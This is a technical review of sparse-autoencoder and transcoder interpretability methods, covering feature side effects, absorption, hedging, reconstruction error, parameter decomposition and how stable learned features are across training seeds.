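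Setting two latents at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). Mueller and colleagues conclude that latents can have side effects without interacting. For example, suppose each unit of one latent raises the score for positive sentiment by 2 and the score for past tense by 1, while each unit of another raises past tense by 3 and positive sentiment by 0.5. If the effects are additive, we can raise sentiment without changing past tense by increasing the first latent by 1 and lowering the second by a third. We could then set each concept separately by adjusting both latents together, instead of using one latent per concept.

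The side effects may have causes other than interference between overlapping directions. An intervention at five times the normal maximum is very strong and may itself disrupt the network. The classifiers also read the final layer, many steps after the intervention, so some of the side effects may be ordinary causation, which independent settability allows.

### Side effects of single latents

The same caution applies to newer measurements, which mostly record what happens in a later layer. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added the directions of 300 latents, one at a time, in each of four language models and counted how many later latents changed noticeably. If overlap were the main cause, latents with directions close to many others should have more side effects. In GPT-2 small they did, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M,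 the dictionary's geometry predicted this count poorly, and a latent's direct effect on the output predicted it better.

The dictionary can also exaggerate the disturbance. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring latents, for example 16 out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's autoencoder kept. Reducing it by a tenth did so in only 19 to 25 per cent.

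When the set of selected latents changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in latent values. Many had scores close to the cutoff, so a tiny change in the network could make a latent's value jump from zero. In an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. Much of the apparent disturbance therefore comes from the rule for selecting latents.

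### How much independence is enough

Defenders of features can reply that approximate independence is enough for science. For example, doctors learn from trials of a drug that lowers LDL even though the drug has other effects. This is reasonable, but it requires a standard for how much dependence is acceptable.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) calculates how much changing one feature disturbs the readings of the others. Changing a feature by δ changes the reading of any other feature by δ times the dot product of their directions, so the total squared disturbance is δ² times the sum of the squared dot products. For the three directions in the plane, this sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

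A mathematical bound implies that, for *d* features in *m* dimensions, the average of this sum is at least *d*/*m* − 1. For three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 0.5. Miller and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 latents in Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, so the sum must average at least 27. No training method can remove this disturbance, but it can be spread across the other features. An even spread would change each of their readings by only about 2 per cent of δ, which a threshold could filter out.

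Researchers trained a dictionary to make its directions more nearly perpendicular, then adjusted the language model to work with it. In 3,960 tests on maths problems, they swapped the latent for one first name with the latent for another. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2 per cent of the time without the extra training and 74.9 per cent with the strongest version of it, and the model's accuracy at maths didn't change significantly. The extra training made features easier to set, but partly by changing the network, so the result doesn't show that the original network had features that were as easy to set.

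Even a small disturbance to the other features' readings can affect the output if later layers are sensitive to it, so its size alone doesn't show whether an effect comes from the chosen feature. A better test is to set the feature, restore the other active features' readings to their earlier values, and check whether the effect on the output stays nearly the same. In 2,304 dimensions, it is usually feasible to restore the twenty or so active readings, though impossible to restore all 65,536. If the effect changes by less than some stated amount, such as a tenth, it is reasonable to attribute it to the chosen feature.

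The result would hold only for the kinds of text and sizes of change tested. Li's figures suggest that small changes are more likely to pass, but passing the test with a 10 per cent reduction wouldn't justify claims about removing the feature or setting it to five times its maximum.

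## Logical overlap between dictionary features

Features can constrain one another through their meanings even if their directions are perpendicular. In a feature hierarchy, a specific feature (the child) is present only when a more general one (the parent) is. A text about a dog is also about an animal, so "dog" implies "animal". The two features resemble Martha's loud "hello" and her "hello", which can't be separate causes in one causal model.

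It is less obvious that the same problem affects the latents a sparse autoencoder learns for such features, because a latent's value is just a number that a researcher can overwrite. Whether two latents overlap depends on what each one learns to represent during training.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. For example, instead of one latent for tokens that start with L, a dictionary may have one for capital L and another for lowercase l. This is fairly harmless because the two latents together still cover every token that starts with L.

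In absorption, the general latent remains but stops being active in some cases, and a specific latent represents the general feature there instead. A latent that seems to represent animals might be active for cats, horses and fish but not for dogs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the phenomenon and explained why training produces it.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

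A sparse autoencoder calculates a latent's value by comparing the activation with a reading direction, which can differ from the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction.

Let **a** and **b** be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "dog". Suppose a text about a dog has the activation **a** + **b**, and a text about any other animal has the activation **a**. One dictionary uses **a** for the first latent and **b** for the second. In another, the first latent measures the activation along **a** − **b** and adds a multiple of **a** to the reconstruction, while the second measures it along **b** and adds a multiple of (**a** + **b**)/√2. On a dog text, the first latent's value is (**a** − **b**)·(**a** + **b**) = 0, so the second must be √2 to reproduce the activation.

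| Text | Values without absorption | Sum | Values with absorption | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly, so the error term is the same for both. With absorption, the "animal" latent means "animal, except dogs". In a collection with five texts about dogs and 15 about other animals, the latents' values add up to 25 without absorption and about 22.1 with it. Counting active latents instead gives 25 and 20. The sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption on either measure.

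Training can also reach this solution gradually, because the penalty on a dog text falls steadily as the degree of absorption, δ, rises from 0 to 1. The first latent reads **a** − δ**b**, so its value on a dog text is 1 − δ, and the second latent supplies the missing δ**a**. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the second latent's direction can grow longer than 1, and the penalty is proportional to 2 − δ. If the direction must have unit length, the penalty is proportional to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41.

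*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the proof covers only this one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead proves that hierarchies create absorbing solutions at which training can get stuck. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another responds to the remaining breeds.

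*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning reliably recovers features when one feature being off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. This condition is close to independent settability, but applies to the data instead of to interventions. The features "animal" and "dog" fail it, because a text without an animal can't have a dog in it.

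The hole can be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time. When both were present, the parent's latent fell from 1 to 0.67 instead of to 0.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few examples to give the first letter of a word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples, and compared it with the best latent in each of many public dictionaries, none of which matched the probes.

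One layer-3 dictionary had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent typically was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

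Setting this latent to zero lowered the model's logit for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's contribution, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction to spell "short", even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

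They then measured how often this happened, counting absorption when the probe classified a token correctly, the letter's main latents were all inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The highest average rates were about 0.35, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

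This is probably an underestimate, because the measure ignores cases in which several latents contribute together or the main latent is weakened but still active. It also can't be used after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, instead measures each latent's contribution along the probe's direction. This works in every layer but no longer tests whether the contribution affects the answer.

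Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and raising the latent for a random letter to its usual value. In the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but it worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. We would expect this if specific latents had absorbed the letter for some words, though the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

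### Stitching and meta-dictionaries

If larger dictionaries only added missing features, training a large enough one would solve these problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether dictionaries approach a unique, complete list of indivisible features.

Their first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary is probably representing the same information twice. For GPT-2 small dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, a latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary largely predicted whether adding it improved the reconstruction. Using a threshold of 0.7, they classed 657 of the larger dictionary's latents as new, including one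 for the phrase "make sure". Adding these reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. The other 879 mostly overlapped with latents in the smaller dictionary.

The second method is to look for parts inside latents. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the directions of 49,152 latents. This meta-dictionary represented each direction as a combination of about four entries. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

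To check the descriptions, the researchers gave another language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-dictionary explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. It also favours sparse solutions, as the original dictionary does, so its entries aren't necessarily indivisible either.

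If a dictionary contains latents for both "Einstein" and "scientist", raising the "Einstein" latent will also add some of the "scientist" direction. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that it has a different defect, called hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes part of one feature into the latent for the other. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error term in the training loss, not from the sparsity penalty.

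We can see why by allowing the animal example only one latent. If its direction is exactly **a**, the squared error is 0 on each of the 15 texts about other animals and 1 on each of the five dog texts, for a total of 5. Tilting the direction towards **b** adds a little error to the 15 texts but removes more from the five. The best angle θ satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × (number of dog texts)/(number of other animal texts)

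which gives about 17 degrees and a total error of about 3.5. The latent's value is then about 0.96 for other animals and 1.25 for dogs, and switching it on always adds a little "dog".

In the researchers' simulation, the child feature was present 20 per cent of the time that the parent was. The formula predicts that the child's share of the latent's direction should be 0.24 times the parent's, and they found about a quarter. Increasing the sparsity penalty didn't help. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other.

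To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still measurable with 65,536. Enlarging a dictionary therefore reduces hedging, but it also creates more opportunities for absorption. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files.

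### Nested and hierarchical dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to prevent absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation alone, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, so early latents can't rely on later ones. If the smallest dictionary has an "animal" latent but no "dog" latent, its squared error on a dog text is 1 when the "animal" latent fires and 2 when it doesn't.

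The table compares this dictionary with a standard one of the same size for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Both average 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. The small innermost dictionary also causes hedging. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's reading direction while hedging adds it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight. In a simulation with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects almost cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each inner dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved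 several scores, but neither problem disappeared.

A Matryoshka dictionary doesn't record which latents are parents of which others. Researchers usually infer this from activity, by checking that the child is active only when the parent is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test isn't enough. A latent for political words such as "Republican" passed the test as a child of a latent for time expressions, because the time latent happened to be weakly active on the same words. One uninterpretable latent, active on 20 per cent of tokens, passed as the parent of many unrelated latents.

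Their own dictionary includes the tree explicitly. It sets a child's value to zero whenever its parent's is zero, and its training encourages both to contribute to the child's concept. In GPT-2 small, it performed about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and found many more coherent parent-child pairs, but unusually many of its latents were never active. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar rule in a two-level dictionary, in which each active latent has its own small dictionary.

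### Ablation, frozen latents and false arrows

These dictionaries differ in how strictly their latents overlap. If "animal" and "dog" have separate directions and neither latent absorbs the other, a researcher can add the "dog" direction to an activation without adding the "animal" direction. No text would produce the resulting state, but it isn't contradictory, because a network could represent a dog while failing to represent an animal. "Dog" implies "animal" because of what the words mean, so a researcher who relies on the labels still has to explain what an intervention for "a dog that isn't an animal" is supposed to test.

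A tree dictionary defines its latents so that setting a parent to zero also sets its child to zero. No intervention can remove "animal" and keep "dog". An experiment that removes the parent therefore measures the combined effect of removing both.

Absorption causes the opposite error. Suppose a later layer uses the activation's component along **a**. Removing the "animal" latent lowers this component by 1 on the 15 texts about other animals and by 0 on the five about dogs, where the latent is already inactive. The average effect is 0.75, although removing the animal direction itself would lower the component by 1 on every text. Removing the "dog" latent also removes **a**, so researchers would attribute the general feature's effect to the specific latent. They can avoid both errors by removing a probe's direction from the whole activation, whichever latents contribute to it, but they need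 labelled examples to find that direction.

Freezing latents can even make us find causes that don't exist. If we change "cat" to "dog" in a text, the animal reading is 1 both times. To measure the effect through the "animal" latent alone, we freeze the "dog" latent at 0. The "animal" latent falls to 0, and so does the reading. If we freeze the "animal" latent at 1 instead, the reading rises to 2. We would report two opposite effects that cancel, although the animal coordinate never changed in the network. This is the same mistake as in the railway model with separate variables for the left and right tracks. The latents divide the cases between them, so freezing one allows a combination that ordinary texts don't produce.

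Arrows between two latents of the same dictionary aren't causal either, because the dictionary calculates both values from the same activation and no step of the network lies between them. If "animal" falls whenever "dog" rises, the pattern comes from the reading direction **a** − **b**, not from one latent suppressing the other.

Latents in different layers, however, can be causally related even when their concepts overlap logically. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits linear maps from an earlier layer's representation of a child concept, such as Japan, to a later layer's representation of its parent, such as Eastern Asia. If the network computes the region from the country, an arrow from an early "Japan" latent to a later "Asia" latent can be causal even though Japan is in Asia by definition, because the network could compute the wrong region.

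### Merging latents into one variable

One possible repair is to merge overlapping latents into a single variable with several values, such as "no animal", "dog" and "other animal". These values are mutually exclusive, and there is no second latent to hold fixed. We can still study the effect of animals in general by comparing "dog" and "other animal" with "no animal".

Some evidence supports this approach. In the dictionaries of Cao and colleagues, children of the same parent were active together less than 3 per cent of the time, so treating them as alternative values is a reasonable approximation. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) intervened on families of related words in Pythia-160m. Adding the direction shared by a family raised the model's score for the general category, but adding the direction of a single member raised it by the same median amount. They attribute the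 effect to the whole family's subspace rather than to a separate parent direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds this idea into training by using subspaces as the dictionary's units.

However, we first have to find the latents that belong together. Joint activity is a poor guide because it suggests false parents and misses complete absorption, where the parent is inactive whenever the child is active. Similarity between their directions may be a better guide, but the "short" latent's similarity to the S probe was only 0.12.

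Merging can also go too far. Leask and colleagues describe a dictionary with nine latents for coloured shapes, such as "blue square". Merging all nine into one variable would remove the overlap but hide the fact that colour and shape can vary separately. A colour variable and a shape variable, with three values each, would be better. A model of spelling and grammar might likewise use one variable for a word's first letter and another for its part of speech. It would then have to leave out the "short" latent, because "short" fixes the first letter and usually the part of speech. Repairing the overlap therefore means discarding some latents as well as merging others.

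### Whether a faithful dictionary must be hierarchical

A different response is that the overlap isn't a defect, because dogs are animals and a dictionary that represents the world's concepts faithfully will have latents that imply one another. This is a good reason to prefer Matryoshka and tree dictionaries, but it doesn't justify absorption, which breaks the hierarchy by excluding dogs from the "animal" latent.

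The dictionary also has to be faithful to the network, whose features may not match human concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares 1,628 human concepts with the structure of a dictionary's latents. Different concepts rarely matched the same part of the structure. But when two concepts were combined, as in "starts with s and has a leading space", the part that matched the combination was the intersection of the two concepts' parts in at most 4 per cent of cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. A hole in a latent therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary is wrong.

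Interventions can help to decide such cases. The experiment on "short" supports a general feature, because the model used the S direction even when the S latent was inactive. If removing that direction had made no difference, the exception might have been a property of the network rather than of the dictionary.

Even if a network represents both "animal" and "dog", a causal model need not include both as separate causes. A graph that contains both a parent latent and its child needs a separate kind of arrow to show that they are related by definition, as total cholesterol and LDL are.

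## Reconstruction error as an omitted variable

Merging or discarding latents can remove logical overlaps, but it doesn't recover the reconstruction error, the part of each activation that no latent describes. A causal graph of the latents alone omits this error, so it usually lacks causal sufficiency, the condition that a model includes every common cause of its variables.

Suppose a graph contains one latent, *f*, and the output, *y*. The earlier layers affect *y* through *f* and also through the error *e*, so they are a common cause of *f* and *y* that the graph omits. In a graph that covers several layers, the error itself can be the omitted common cause. For example, the error in layer 5 can affect both a latent in layer 10 and the output.

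### The size of the bias

Let the output be *y* = *bf* + *ce*, treating the error as a single number for simplicity. If a researcher fits a line to observed values of *f* and *y* and ignores *e*, the slope is

Cov(*f*, *y*)/Var(*f*) = Cov(*f*, *bf* + *ce*)/Var(*f*) = *b* + *c* Cov(*f*, *e*)/Var(*f*)

The last ratio is how much *e* rises, on average, when *f* is higher by 1. If *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and the ratio is 0.25, the estimate is 1.5, although the latent's real effect is 1. Four texts are enough to produce these numbers.

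| *f* | *e* | *y* as observed | *y* after switching *f* and holding *e* fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average output is 0.5 when *f* is 0 and 2 when *f* is 1, a difference of 1.5, but switching *f* by hand changes the output by 1 on every text. The bias can also hide an effect, since a ratio of −0.5 would give an estimate of zero.

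Training a dictionary tends to reduce this correlation, because if the error rose with a latent's value across the training texts, adjusting that latent's direction would make the reconstruction more accurate. But a penalty on the latents' values keeps them too low, so the error contains more of a latent's direction when the latent is more active. The correlation can also return on a narrower set of texts, such as prompts about arithmetic, and training one layer's dictionary doesn't reduce correlations with latents in other layers.

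Direct interventions avoid the bias if they leave the error in place, as adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation does. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction deletes the error. In the last row of the table, setting *f* to 0 this way would lower the output from 3 to 0, and a researcher who compared this with the original run would overstate the latent's effect by a factor of three. Comparing the output with that from an unedited reconstruction would give the right answer here, but not always in a network with non-linear steps.

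Even a correct intervention can have a different effect from the one predicted by a graph that omits the error. Suppose an earlier latent raises *f* by 1 and the error *e* by 0.5. Switching it on raises the output by 2, with 1 × 1 = 1 coming through *f* and 2 × 0.5 = 1 through *e*. A graph of only the latents leaves out the path through *e*, so it predicts a rise of 1.

### What the error contains

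If the error were random noise that later layers ignored, *c* would be close to zero and the omission would be harmless. But the errors damage a language model's predictions about as much as a step of the same size towards another real activation. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that putting a dictionary's reconstructions into a model damaged its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that this gap disappeared in follow-up studies that compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activations. Random changes were a weak comparison because networks are less sensitive to random directions.

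Engels and colleagues then tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the dictionary, it predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, and between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length. These results suggest that the dictionaries consistently miss some subspaces. They don't show that the error is correlated with the latents, because the activation contains the error as well as the latents' contributions.

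In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less of the predictable error than smaller ones, but about as much of the unpredictable error. Features that a larger dictionary could learn are therefore probably in the predictable part. To check this, the researchers trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part. The autoencoders left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59 per cent in the unpredictable part, and the latents for the predictable part were slightly easier to interpret. Both differences are small. Both parts also harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither can be dismissed as noise.

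### How much performance is lost

Researchers often measure the damage by the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. A common score is the "loss recovered", which *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines as

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction)/(loss with zeros − original loss)

where "with zeros" means replacing the activation with zeros. This score can be flattering. If the original loss is 2.5, the reconstruction raises it to 3 and zeros raise it to 12, the score is 9/9.5, or about 95 per cent, because zeros do so much damage.

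The effect of reconstruction error can also be measured as the fraction of the model's original training compute that would have produced the same loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites an earlier result for GPT-4, in which replacing one layer's activations with a 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions reduced the model's performance to what 10 per cent of its training compute would have achieved.

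Many newer error figures come from transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for two Anthropic models. By a normalised measure, the largest ones left about 11.5 per cent of the blocks' output unexplained in an 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the research model's largest transcoder replaced all its feed-forward blocks, the most probable next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original model was very confident, so the remaining ones were fairly hard.

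In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base. The transcoders left between 27 and 32 per cent of the variance unexplained on new text, and one version left more than 40 per cent unexplained in layers 15 to 19.

Unexplained variance is an unreliable guide to missing causes, because the effect of an omission depends on *c* as well as on the size of *e*. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active neurons in each feed-forward block and trained a linear correction for the result. This left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but it reproduced the model's predictions better. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match those predictions. Still, adding terms that reduced the unexplained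 variance didn't improve the predictions, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems not to affect the output.

### Error nodes in circuit graphs

A researcher can add the error to the graph instead of ignoring it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2024 with sparse feature circuits, which are causal graphs of a dictionary's latents and errors. Ameisen and colleagues use error nodes in their attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt.

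The corrected model replaces the original model's feed-forward blocks with transcoder features, adds back each block's error on a given prompt as a constant, and freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others. It then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same correction, points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

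An error node in the graph has arrows to later features and the output, but none into it. To measure how much depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues scale the arrows into each node so that their absolute strengths add up to 1, then follow every path to the output. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the tokens.

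One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores on the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores because errors accumulate along a path, and graphs from per-layer transcoders tend to have longer paths. If 80 per cent of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, 64 per cent can be traced back through two steps and 41 per cent through four. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues report average scores over 100 prompts of up to 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement.

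Error nodes make the contributions to each feature add up correctly and show where the dictionary is failing, but they don't show what information the error carries or where it came from. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model refused a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

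The graph also keeps its errors constant when somebody changes an early feature, although the network recomputes everything after that feature, including whatever the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the corrected one. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The constant errors are probably one reason, though the transcoder may also compute its outputs differently from the network. Still, across 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it from the model, so the graphs are a reasonable source of hypotheses for experiments, which is how Ameisen and colleagues use them.

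### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary reduces the error, but Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, and the unpredictable part of the error hardly shrank in the middle layers. A better procedure for choosing the latents' values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent, but it also left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Larger dictionaries also tend to have more absorption, so reducing the omitted part can make the included variables worse.

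Zhuo and colleagues allowed their transcoder 360 active latents per token. Letting it use more of them in layers that were hard to reconstruct reduced unexplained variance slightly, from 27.64 per cent with equal numbers in every layer to 27.07 per cent.

### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations before and after a feed-forward block, but not the non-linear computation between them. A transcoder replaces that computation, so a researcher can calculate one feature's direct effect on another in a given prompt without tracing it through the block's neurons.

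However, this leaves out how the attention patterns form. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues' graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it.

A transcoder may also compute the right output through different steps from the network's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features across seven steps, while the cross-layer transcoder combined them into features in the first layer. Combining them makes the graph easier to read, but if the network strengthens the signal layer by layer, the graph omits intermediate steps where somebody could intervene. This mismatch could remain even if the error on the training texts were zero.

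### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, the method trains components that add up to the original network, with only a few active on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute the approach needs and made it less sensitive to its settings.

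The 2026 version by Braun and colleagues works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, plus a remainder.
2. Train a second network to estimate how necessary each simple matrix is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
3. Weaken the unnecessary matrices by random amounts, and also by amounts chosen to do the most damage, and penalise any change in the output.
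4. Penalise the use of many matrices at once, as well as matrices that are needed too often.

The remainder plays a similar role to a dictionary's reconstruction error, but it is a fixed set of weights rather than a new vector for each prompt. A researcher can therefore calculate how it responds to any input or intervention.

Braun and colleagues decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple matrices, plus a remainder that the matrices didn't capture. About 10,000 of the matrices were in use, around 205 of them at each token. Omitting only the remainder raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72, the loss expected from training with 82 per cent of the original compute. Also omitting or weakening the supposedly unnecessary matrices raised the loss to between 2.84 and 3.02, equivalent to between 27 and 8 per cent of the compute. The method balanced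 accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders when each used its standard training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives.

The matrices that a graph leaves out can still affect the output. For the text "The princess lost her crown", six matrices were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 after "lost", compared with 0.586 in the full model. But when Braun and colleagues weakened the other matrices in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a graph of 150 matrices, the probability in the same kind of test was 0.443, though the researchers did not try to explain the whole graph.

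## Whether the same features return when the method changes

A sparse autoencoder, a transcoder and a weight decomposition divide the same network into different variables, so critics can argue that the variables are artifacts of the method. We can test this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random starting point of a dictionary's training, the sample of texts or the type of dictionary. A variable that belongs to the network should return after such a change, but disappear if we undo the network's own training.

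### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same texts in the same order but different seeds, the numbers that determine each autoencoder's random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if its reading direction and its output direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. The two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders of about 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

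With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no match in any other. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

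Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent's output direction reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these dictionaries were smaller and the reading directions didn't have to match. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing at least 95 per cent of the time, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing at most 5 per cent of the time. Training on ten times as many tokens still left about 8 per cent unstable.

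The type of dictionary made a large difference. The table compares the standard type, which penalizes latents' values, with TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest values, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on values | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
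| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The last two explain the same share of the variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable latents, so instability depends at least partly on the method.

### Different axes for the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable latents from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. However, the damage to predictions was averaged over ordinary text, so a latent for an unusual citation format could still matter on the few texts where it is active.

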